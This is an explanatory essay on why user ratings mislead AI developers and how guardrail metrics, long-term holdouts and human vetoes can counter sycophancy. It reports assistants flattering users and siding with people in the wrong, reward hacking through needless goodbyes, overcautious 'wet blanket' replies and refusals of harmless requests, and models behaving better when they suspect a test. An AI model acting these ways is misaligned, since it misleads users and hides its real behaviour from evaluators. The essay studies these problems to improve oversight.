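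Pleasing users and helping them often go together. Han and colleagues generally found a positive correlation between their scores for hearts and for helpfulness. If an assistant misreads a question or ignores an instruction, the user will be justifiably annoyed.

A thumbs-down therefore usually indicates a real fault. The main exceptions are correct but unwelcome answers, such as the valid refusals that Meta's hearts model sometimes gave low scores to. Meta tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this reduced the bias only slightly. It then left most of them in and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

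Whether a satisfied user has also been well served is another matter, and several studies have now tested it directly.

### Users prefer the assistant that agrees

In an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, Braden Hall and William Hart asked 438 people to choose a relationship problem that was bothering them and discuss it with a chatbot. Some talked to a chatbot that validated their views, some to one that challenged them, and some to a popular model with its default settings. In *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about the study, Lee (2026) reports that people liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and worked through their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental effort.

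The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, which suggests that ordinary assistants already tend to agree with users, at least on this subject.

Lee doesn't report how large the differences were, and people can feel they have learned something without learning it. Still, the experiment shows that "user satisfaction" can rank the same chatbots in opposite orders, depending on what users are asked. A company would pick the validating version if it asked people whether they had enjoyed the chat, and the challenging version if it asked whether they had learned anything. A thumbs-up button doesn't specify which of these questions users should answer.

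Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked at what agreement does to people's behaviour towards others. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the community had decided that they were. Eleven AI models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. (The models had to answer with the forum's abbreviation for one verdict or the other, so this figure doesn't show how they would have worded their advice. The team ran the tests between March and August 2025, and newer models may do better.)

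Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. One of these also varied the tone of the reply, and the other told some participants that a human had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions. The table shows how siding with participants changed their answers, in points on seven-point scales.

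| Effect of agreement | Imagined quarrel, varied tone | Imagined quarrel, human or AI label | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

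Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel. Among those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeing one. This is more convincing than the questionnaire answers because people wrote apologies instead of only saying that they might.

The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments but the weakest evidence that users reward bad advice. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done. Some participants must have behaved well, so the disapproving chatbot served them badly and they were right to rate it lower.

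The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because the forum's verdict is a standard independent of both the user and the chatbot. People rated the agreeing reply higher even though it was wrong by that standard, but they were only pretending to have a quarrel. Neither design included a neutral reply, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The experiments therefore compare flattery with disapproval, and a tactful answer that raised the other person's side might have scored better than either.

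The effect on ratings is fairly small. Judging from the margin of error in the live chat, if one user of each version were picked at random, the user of the agreeing version would give the higher rating roughly 59 times in 100, counting ties as half. A company reading individual comments would hardly notice the difference, but it can still steer a model over thousands of rounds of training.

### Why a better-worded question may not help

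Asking users whether the assistant was fair, instead of whether they liked it, would not reliably detect sycophancy, because an adviser who agrees with people who are sure they are right can seem fair to them. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, summarises three other experiments in which the question would have favoured the sycophantic chatbots. Participants saw those chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the live chat run by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the agreeing chatbot objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one.

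When people were told that an AI had written the reply, they rated its quality lower and trusted it less, but it changed their view of the quarrel just as much. A reply can therefore get a lower rating without doing less harm.

Hall and Hart's question about learning looks more promising, since the challenging chatbot at least scored higher on it. But it would probably not stay reliable for long as a reward, because a model can make people feel they have learned something by adding a surprising fact or a name for their problem, even if neither is useful to them.

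Without asking the user anything, reviewers could also count how often an assistant's answers mention the other person in a conflict or consider their point of view. Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeing replies were much less likely to do either. If this measure became a target, it too could be gamed, because one dutiful sentence about the other person's feelings would be enough to count.

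### Harm that users notice and harm that they don't

Experiments with paid participants can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call these outcomes disempowerment. They mostly measured the potential for it, because a transcript rarely reveals what a person values.

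Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, such as Claude confirming a delusion or supplying invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in under 1% of those on software development.

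Software made up about 40% of all use. A product-wide average satisfaction score therefore mostly reflects conversations where this danger is small. The average could look good even if ratings of personal advice were misleading.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

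When harm had actually occurred, ratings differed by the type of harm. Some users had adopted false beliefs, such as that there was a conspiracy against them, and had shown it by what they said or did. Most of them went on believing, and their conversations still got more thumbs-up than average. Other users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it. Some said, "It wasn't me." Conversations like these, in which people had acted against their own values, got far fewer thumbs-up than average.

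Thumbs ratings seem to record harm quite well once the user has noticed it. This result is partly built into the method, because Sharma and colleagues often identified the second group by their expressions of regret, and people who have just said they regret something will naturally press thumbs-down. But the result for the first group, who had a reason to be dissatisfied and didn't know it, isn't circular in that way.

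The study can't show that disempowering answers caused the high ratings. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people who go to an assistant for validation may rate any answer highly. Claude models also did the classifying. More than 95% of their judgements fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers would favour disempowering ones, as users' thumbs ratings had. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches. If the model favoured disempowering answers, their share among the selected answers would rise with batch size, and if it penalised them,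 the share would fall. The share barely changed, so the reward model neither reproduced the preference in users' ratings nor corrected it.

User ratings may also come to measure different things as assistants improve. Between late 2024 and late 2025, potentially disempowering conversations became more common among those that users rated. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but one explanation they suggest is that better models give users fewer obvious failures to complain about, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback. If that is right, the case for user ratings gets weaker over time, because a thumbs-down for a wrong answer is very useful and a better assistant will collect fewer of them.

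### When more use means less benefit

When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o for flattering users, it published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. The post doesn't say how OpenAI would measure that. The long-term measure every company already has is how much people use the product and whether they come back.

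*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why that number can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' welfare. It compares the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

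Their model divides a user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, if it appeals, moves straight on to the next. The considered self decides whether to open the app at all, and gets to decide whether to leave only when the impulsive self isn't interested. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self, for as long as it remains interested.
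- *W* is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the considered self is getting something out of it. This lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each is worth *v* − *W* after subtracting the value of the lost time. In the second, the considered self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going. This lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs the user *W*. Adding the phases together gives

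average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness has a plus sign in the first formula and a minus sign in the second. To see the effect with invented figures, let *v* be 1.5 and *W* be 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.50 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.50 |
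| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| As moreish as users will bear | 0.80 | 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| More interesting instead | 0.867 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

The last two rows have the same session length, so a company that sees only that number can't tell them apart. In one, the user gets nothing out of the visit, and in the other, the user gains 50% more than before.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only how moreish its content is, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. If the content becomes any more moreish, the user decides on reflection to stop opening the app. The company therefore sees use climb steadily and then collapse. Retention is a poor warning sign because, in this model, it doesn't fall until the user's whole benefit has gone.

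Moreish content can benefit users. In another of the paper's examples, the qualities that appeal to the impulsive self also make each item more valuable, so the user gains from them up to a point. The model doesn't estimate how much real use is driven by impulse and how much by value. It only shows that session length can't distinguish between them.

This also applies to assistants, except that the item becomes a single exchange, and the hook might be a compliment or a closing offer to do one more thing. But a person with a broken spreadsheet wants to fix it and leave. A better assistant would shorten that visit, so for this kind of work, people may use an assistant less because it helps them more.

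The other change makes the problem worse. In the model, the considered self can be tempted, but it correctly estimates the value of a visit and stays away when that value is negative. The Claude users who kept believing in a conspiracy couldn't make that estimate. People who don't know that an assistant is harming them may keep using it well after they would have quit in the model.

### One conversation, rated twice

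Suppose a man lent his sister money for a car. She hasn't repaid it, and late one evening he sees her holiday photos online. He asks an assistant whether he should tell the rest of the family about the loan.

The assistant could tell him that he has been more than patient and draft a message for the family's group chat. Or it could say that his anger makes sense, but point out that he doesn't know who paid for the holiday and that the two of them never agreed on a repayment date, and suggest that he phone her first.

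Six signals of satisfaction all favour the first answer. When he gets it, he presses thumbs-up, and he would have voted for it if the company had shown him both. He types "exactly what I needed", so a model classifies him as satisfied from the conversation, and that night he gives five stars in a survey. He sends the draft unchanged, which counts as a successful outcome, just as it does when a programmer keeps the assistant's code. He returns the next day because his sister has replied and he needs help with the argument.

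A month later, he has learned that the holiday was a present from a friend. His sister has paid him back but no longer speaks to him, and he now gives the conversation two stars. If he had phoned her, the call would have been awkward, but they would have agreed on instalments. He might have given advice to phone her three stars on the night and five a month later.

The story could also end in two other ways. Perhaps nobody ever tells him about the friend, so he still thinks his sister is selfish and still gives five stars, and the later survey misses the harm as well. Or perhaps she really had been avoiding him, and the message got his money back with no lasting damage. Then the first answer served him well and the thumbs-up was right. His rating on the night would be the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

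Asking users again later is therefore a limited improvement. Fewer people will answer, some will have forgotten the conversation, and much of what they report will depend on things the assistant doesn't control, such as how a sister behaved. A company comparing two versions of an assistant this way would need a great many replies, and would have to assign the versions at random so that these outside influences evened out.

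### Users as adults

A good objection to this argument is that users are adults who know their own lives better than a company does. If they want reassurance, it isn't obvious that an engineer should decide they need a lecture instead. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the considered self is the real person and the impulsive self is an obstacle. But an hour of silly conversation can be a pleasure that someone is entitled to.

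Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that replaces a user's judgement with its own also disempowers the user, even if it is designed to help. They acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. If a company responded to these findings by building the disapproving chatbot from the live-chat experiment, that chatbot would be worse than a flattering one for users who were in the right.

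One way to respect users is to let them choose the assistant's manner. OpenAI argued that a single default couldn't suit its 500 million weekly users, and promised a choice of several personalities. Changing an assistant's manner may not be technically hard. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree reduced replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%, but doubts that many people would want such a setting.

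A preference deserves more weight when people know what they are choosing. Participants who praised the objectivity of a chatbot that agreed with them thought they were getting an outside opinion, which is one reason not to read their ratings as an informed preference for flattery.

More direct evidence would be easy to collect. At the end of the live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues told participants whether their chatbot had been set to agree or disagree. A second rating at that point would have shown whether people still valued the agreement once they knew it was automatic. A sharp drop in ratings would seriously weaken the reply.

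A company could also ask users, at a calm moment, whether they want reassurance or frankness when they bring a personal problem. It could then assign the two styles at random, collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings right after each conversation, and ask users a month later how they feel about the response they got. If people who had requested frankness gave more thumbs-up to reassurance but later regretted getting it, the company should follow their original request rather than their ratings. If people who chose reassurance were still glad of it once they knew how things had turned out, the company would need a better reason than its own taste to overrule them.

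User satisfaction might miss some of the harm from an assistant's advice, because the advice also affects people other than the user. Cheng and colleagues measured damage to people's willingness to apologise and make amends, and some of that harm falls on whoever was owed the apology. For example, a sister whose debts the user posted in the family chat can't rate the assistant's advice.

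## Guardrail metrics and long-running experiments

Every measure of satisfaction misses something, so a company that replaces one with another will still have gaps, just different ones. It can also keep its main metric and add guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set amount, whatever happens to the main one. For example, a news site could choose headlines by clicks but reject any headline if too many of the readers who click on it leave within ten seconds.

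Some harms take longer to appear than an ordinary test lasts, so platforms also use holdout groups, users who stay on an old version for months while everyone else gets updates. *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, a presentation on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, explains that Facebook's holdout users see none of the changes under test, so the company can measure the combined effect of many changes. The presentation's nine-year study of advertising used this holdout.

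### An exact rule for releasing a change

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that the music service Spotify uses. Suppose there is one main metric, and higher is better on every metric. In its basic form, the rule is to release a change only if

- the lower confidence bound on the change in the main metric is above zero, and
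- the lower confidence bound on the change in each guardrail is above −*m*, where *m* is the largest loss that the company decided beforehand to accept.

The lower confidence bound is roughly the worst effect that is still consistent with the data. In one of Spotify's examples, a team wants people to listen to more music, and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, in case the extra music only replaces podcast listening.

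The following invented results show how the rule works when the company will accept a loss of up to 1% on a guardrail.

| Test | Estimated change in the guardrail | Confidence interval | Above −1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.0% | −1.6% to +1.6% | No |
| Large | −0.2% | −0.7% to +0.3% | Yes |
| Very large | −0.5% | −0.7% to −0.3% | Yes |

The small test fails even though its estimate is zero, because it can't rule out a loss of more than 1%. Many teams would check only whether the guardrail had fallen by a statistically significant amount, and the small test would pass that check. Almost any change would pass if the test were small enough, which helps a team that wants to launch. Spotify's rule prevents this by requiring evidence that the harm is small.

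The very large test shows a definite loss that is within the limit. Spotify's full rule blocks this release too, because no metric may get significantly worse. The rule also requires a sound experiment, which includes checking that the groups are the planned sizes.

An experiment needs more users as it adds guardrails. If each guardrail test has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless change, that change will clear ten independent guardrails less than 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of ten). Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by increasing the power of each test. With ten guardrails and one main metric, each test needs about 98% power to give a good change an 80% chance of approval. At the usual 5% significance level, that takes roughly 2.3 times as many users as a test with 80% power. A large platform has enough users for this, but a small team will be tempted to drop some guardrails.

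Teams also have to set the limits before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team whose change caused a 1.3% loss can decide afterward that a 1.5% loss is acceptable.

### A bug that improved Bing's numbers

During an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's leaders wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so by those goals the bug appeared to be a success.

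People searched again because their first search had failed, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now more relevant than the results beside them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and does well until its customers leave.

To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into parts:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

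A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. As an invented example, suppose people normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in total. With bad results, they might have 9.6 sessions with 2.3 queries each, or about 22 in total. The total rises by 10% because people have to work harder in each session, and this hides the fact that they are coming back less often.

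Kohavi and colleagues chose sessions per user as a key part of Bing's main measure, reasoning that satisfied people return. They thought queries per session should usually go down, but only if people were finding what they wanted, because the number also falls when people give up. The total number of users could not be used to judge an experiment, since the experimenters set the size of each group.

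They give no figure for sessions per user during the bug, so this case shows that query counts can be misleading, but not that sessions per user would have revealed the problem. A later experiment is better evidence for sessions per user. Bing deliberately made its results less relevant, and users first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually came back less often. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment in its review of what 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, know about predicting slow effects.

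Running a test longer barely improves the precision of sessions per user. Most metrics become more precise in a longer test because more people enter it, but with sessions per user, the differences between users grow faster than the average as the weeks pass, which cancels most of the gain. A company that wants more precision needs more users per day. A longer test is mainly useful for catching effects that arrive late.

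Bad experiences can also outlast the experiment. After another bug at Bing, the affected users' behaviour had not fully recovered three months later.

### The same sum for an assistant

The number of messages people send to an assistant splits in the same way:

messages per user = conversations per user × messages per conversation

Someone who needs a spreadsheet formula and gets a wrong one will write back, perhaps three or four times. Incomplete answers would therefore raise the number of messages, just as Bing's bug raised the number of queries, and a company that aimed for more messages would reward them. Aiming for fewer messages per conversation isn't safe either, because the number falls both when the assistant gets the formula right the first time and when it says goodbye to someone who hasn't finished, as Meta's did. The company would have to use the message count only for conversations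 in which the user got what they came for.

Conversations per user is the counterpart of Bing's preferred metric. If a company counts every new chat window as a conversation, an assistant that ends conversations too early could raise the number, because users would open another window to carry on. Bing's rule, which ends a session only after 30 minutes without activity, would count both windows as one conversation.

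Even a careful count of conversations per user would not detect flattery. Sessions per user works for a search engine because poor results drive people away. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more eager to return to an assistant that wrongly took their side. A rise in conversations per user could therefore mean that the assistant had become more useful or more flattering, so the company needs a guardrail that doesn't depend on users' wish to come back.

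### How Google measured what users had learned

Google's search ads created a slower version of Bing's problem. More ads on a results page bring in more clicks at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers called ads blindness. They also looked for the opposite, ads sightedness, in which good ads make people more willing to click.

A long A/B test alone can't measure this learning well. The two groups see different ads throughout, so a difference in clicks could come from that day's ads or from habits formed over months. The effect of the day's ads is usually much larger, and it varies with the seasons and with other changes to the system. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to address this problem.

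One way to measure what people learn during an ad test is to show both groups identical ads after it ends. Any difference that remains must come from that learning. This gives a clear answer, but only after the test, which typically lasted about three months.

The other way gives an answer while the test is still running. Each day, the researchers drew a fresh set of users who normally saw the ordinary ads and showed them the experimental ones for that day only. They compared these users with people who had been seeing the experimental ads for weeks. Both groups saw the same ads that day and differed only in what they had seen before.

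Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the abstract of the full paper, attributes the direction of the change to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, including the pages the ads led to.

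This could change a decision. Suppose, again with invented figures, that extra ads raise clicks by 5% at once, but users then become 8% less likely to click. The company ends up with 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of its original clicks, a loss of about 3%. Google found strong effects of this kind on smartphones and cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, though they don't say how much revenue changed. They were Google employees writing about their own work, but the finding is more credible because the design is strong and the company acted on the result by removing ads.

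An AI company could use the same design to study flattery. It could give one group of users a more flattering assistant than another group for three months, then move everyone to the same assistant. If the first group then checked fewer of the assistant's claims than the second, or gave lower ratings to the same frank answers, those users would have learned to do so from the earlier flattery. Lower ratings would be especially useful to know about, because they would mean that flattery changes the ratings the company relies on to detect it.

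### Notifications, and other effects that changed direction

In an experiment lasting more than a year, Facebook sent some users only the notifications it judged relevant to them. Their time on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than the comparison group's. Sigerson and colleagues, citing Meta's own account, report the direction of the change but not its size. An ordinary two-week test would have led Facebook to reject the idea. A likely explanation is that people pay more attention to notifications when fewer of them are junk, as Google found with ads.

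Sigerson and colleagues list other cases where the early result was a poor guide.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends fewer, more relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook removes some quality checks from its ranking | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after three months |
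| Pinterest adds alert badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |

In the first three rows the effect changed sign, while the badges still had a benefit, but a smaller one. Such reversals are rare. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decisions at two weeks and at two months agreed 95% of the time. Kohavi and colleagues couldn't find any experiment at Microsoft in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts Sigerson consulted thought published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories.

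The reassuring figures are also biased, though. Two months is too short to detect an effect like the one in Facebook's notification test. And companies usually stop tests that look very bad early on, so a test may end before its results would have recovered.

Reversals also cluster in a few areas, including content quality. That should worry AI companies, since making an assistant more flattering changes the quality of its content. If flattery behaves like clickbait, its early metrics will look good. It may also be worse than clickbait because users may not notice it, whereas people generally find out that a headline has misled them.

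A short test can get the direction of an effect right and still badly understate its size. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If it approaches that size along a smooth curve like Google's, a two-week test would measure only a little over a quarter of it. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month test at the music service Pandora that compared nine levels of advertising among almost 35 million listeners. According to Sigerson and colleagues, some effects after a year were more than double those at two months.

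Companies would like to predict a change's long-term effect from early data. In the Pandora study, several methods that relied on correlations between users, as Meta's link between hearts and retention did, gave wrong estimates of the ads' long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign, even with detailed statistical controls. An early measure that predicts well can also stop doing so once people optimize for it. One expert gave the example of a platform that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days.

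Holdout groups also help detect small losses that build up slowly. Twenty releases that each lower a guardrail metric by 0.5% will together lower it by about 9.5%, and every release may pass if the tests are too small to detect a 0.5% loss. Comparing current users with a holdout group that stayed on the old version throughout would reveal the total loss.

### A minimum in place of a weight

Developers can use guardrails during training as well as at release. In the example of the flawed business plan, the flattering answer had the highest weighted sum once *w*, the weight on user approval, went above 0.14. The developers could instead reject any answer that scores below 0.75 on helpfulness, however much users would like it.

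The table repeats the plain answer, the plain answer that opens with a compliment, and the flattering one. It adds a fourth, halfway between the plain and flattering answers. All four score 0.90 on safety.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Approval | Total at *w* = 0.1 | Total at *w* = 0.3 | Meets the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.860 | 0.920 | Yes |
| Plain with a compliment | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.868 | 0.958 | Yes |
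| Halfway | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.850 | 0.960 | Yes, just |
| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.840 | 1.000 | No |

The floor rejects the flattering answer at any weight, even *w* = 10, and would still do so if another team changed the other weights. Weakening the main reward, as OpenAI thinks it did in April 2025, can give the flattering answer the highest score under a weighted sum but has no effect on a floor.

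However, the weights still determine which of the answers that meet the floor scores highest. At *w* = 0.3, that is the halfway answer, which is exactly at the floor, so training would push answers down to the floor and stop there. A floor therefore limits the damage from too high a weight, but developers still have to choose a sensible weight.

Han and colleagues proposed a constraint of this kind for Meta's assistant but left testing it to future work. They expected the helpfulness model to penalize needless goodbyes but not those given when the user was leaving. That is plausible, but the version they trained with a weight of 0.1 gives some reason for doubt. Its responses included "bye" far more often than before, yet its average helpfulness score fell only slightly. A helpfulness floor low enough to allow ordinary answers might also allow many of these goodbyes.

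Setting the floor is also harder than the example suggests. Because a reward model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, its scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale. A score of 0.75 might be poor for a simple question and excellent for a hard one. A more workable approach would be to compare each answer's score with that of the old assistant's answer to the same prompt and allow only a small drop, as Spotify does with its guardrails.

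Errors in the helpfulness score can also let through answers that should fall below the floor. If the score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, an answer whose true helpfulness is 0.70 will clear the floor about 16% of the time. Meta's training drew four candidate answers to each prompt and kept the best. With four such candidates, all equally flattering and with independent errors, the chance that at least one clears the floor is about half.

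A company could also use approval as a guardrail. Han and colleagues suggest blocking any new version that is predicted to get fewer hearts, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. If hearts served only this purpose, developers would have little reason to push them higher. But if one release was too flattering and users liked it, a later release that removed the flattery would lower approval and be blocked. Facebook similarly refused to extend a fix for misinformation because the fix would have reduced its engagement metric.

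### Testing for sycophancy before release

A company can also use sycophancy as a guardrail metric if it can measure it without relying on users' reactions. The basic method is to write prompts where the pleasing answer and the right answer differ. A user might insist on a wrong date or ask for praise for a flawed plan. People or another model then judge whether the assistant gives in. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy when it launched the April 2025 update.

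Published safety reports now include such tests. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also tracked what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, and found that they had become slightly more common.

Using both measures lets a company see whether it has made an assistant more honest or merely harsher. An assistant that criticised everything would score perfectly on a test for flattery alone, yet be as useless as the disapproving chatbot in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Sonnet 5 improved a lot on one measure and declined slightly on the other, which suggests that it mostly became more honest, and perhaps a little harsher.

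OpenAI checks safety in a similar way. It reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. If the company had measured only how the model handled unsafe requests, it could have improved the score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

A good result in these tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves with users. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

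Test prompts also differ from real use. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that teams there roll back about 42% of the experiments they launch because a secondary metric, such as crash rate or retention, gets worse, and that no offline evaluation had flagged those problems. The figure may not carry over to AI assistants, since recommending content differs from giving advice. But it is a good reason to use pre-release tests to filter out bad candidates and still run the A/B test with guardrails.

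A worse score also doesn't always stop a release. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the responses, so the release may have been reasonable. Still, a company that decides how much a result matters after seeing it can rationalize a release more easily than one that follows a rule like Spotify's.

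### What the guardrails miss

A guardrail covers only the harms that somebody thought to measure. Meta's team knew that models often learn to write longer answers to score higher with a reward model, so they checked length, which changed by no more than 2%. They had no check ready for goodbyes. They noticed those by reading conversations, and only then could they count how often the word appeared.

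The choice of guardrails and limits can also determine whether a version passes, and statistics can't determine which limit is right. Suppose Meta had used hearts as its main metric and allowed helpfulness to fall by up to 0.1 points and unsafe answers to hostile prompts to rise by up to one percentage point. The version with a weight of 0.1 would have passed on hearts and helpfulness but failed on safety, because unsafe answers rose from 11.4% to 12.8%. With a safety limit of two percentage points, it would have passed all three, even without any allowance for uncertainty in the estimates.

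People and models can game a minimum just as they can game a target. Gawker set a minimum for taking part in the comments, and posting "great point!" was enough to meet it. An assistant required to mention a flaw in a business plan could mention it in the last line, after four paragraphs of praise. Where a minimum could become a formality, the company needs to keep checking whether answers that only just meet it are good enough.

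Time is the hardest limit for AI companies. Google's studies of ads took about three months each, and Facebook's notifications needed up to a year to show their benefit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and the company has already released later versions. A year-long holdout that began with that release would keep its users on an outdated model until June 2027. By the end, the two groups would differ in so many ways that nobody could attribute the result to flattery.

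A company could get around this by holding back a training practice instead of a model. For every release, it would train one version with user approval in the reward and one without, and keep each user on the same kind of version throughout. Everyone would get up-to-date models, and after a year the comparison would show what rewarding approval does to people over several releases. The extra cost depends on the size of the model. At Meta, each round of reinforcement learning took 256 graphics processors one or two days, which a large company could easily afford to do twice. Training the largest current models costs far more, but the company could run the comparison on a smaller assistant that many people use.

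## Human judgement that can overrule the numbers

People often notice that something is wrong before they have measured it, as Meta's team did with its assistant's needless goodbyes. A judgement veto lets named people act at that point by rejecting a story, a ranking or a new model that the metric favours, without having to justify the decision with another number.

Consulting reviewers is weaker than giving them a veto, because they can object at any length but somebody else decides. A company can easily mistake one arrangement for the other, since they look identical whenever the reviewers agree with the metric or win the argument. But when the numbers look good, the reviewers still object and nobody changes their mind, the release stops if the reviewers hold a veto and can go ahead if the company only consults them.

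### The Pope and Katy Perry

In 2013, The Sun used software from Visual Revenue that predicted how much interest each story would attract and recommended where to place it on the homepage. When it recommended placing Katy Perry above a new pope, Derek Brown, the paper's digital editor, overruled it. Petre recounts that Brown told this story on a conference panel with Visual Revenue's founder. Brown called the software really valuable and added, "you kind of have to ignore it sometimes." He said similar cases came up every day.

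Brown accepted that readers might well prefer Katy Perry in a bikini that day, as the software predicted, but he thought the Pope was the more important story. More accurate software would not have changed his mind, because it didn't measure what he was trying to achieve.

Overruling the numbers was easy for Brown. He could rearrange the page in moments without asking anybody, and a mistake would have lost the paper some clicks until he moved the stories back. The evidence is also only his own anecdote about his good sense, with no traffic figures. It does show that an editor routinely made the final decision even at a tabloid, where one might expect editors to follow the numbers.

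### Gawker puts editors in charge of bonuses

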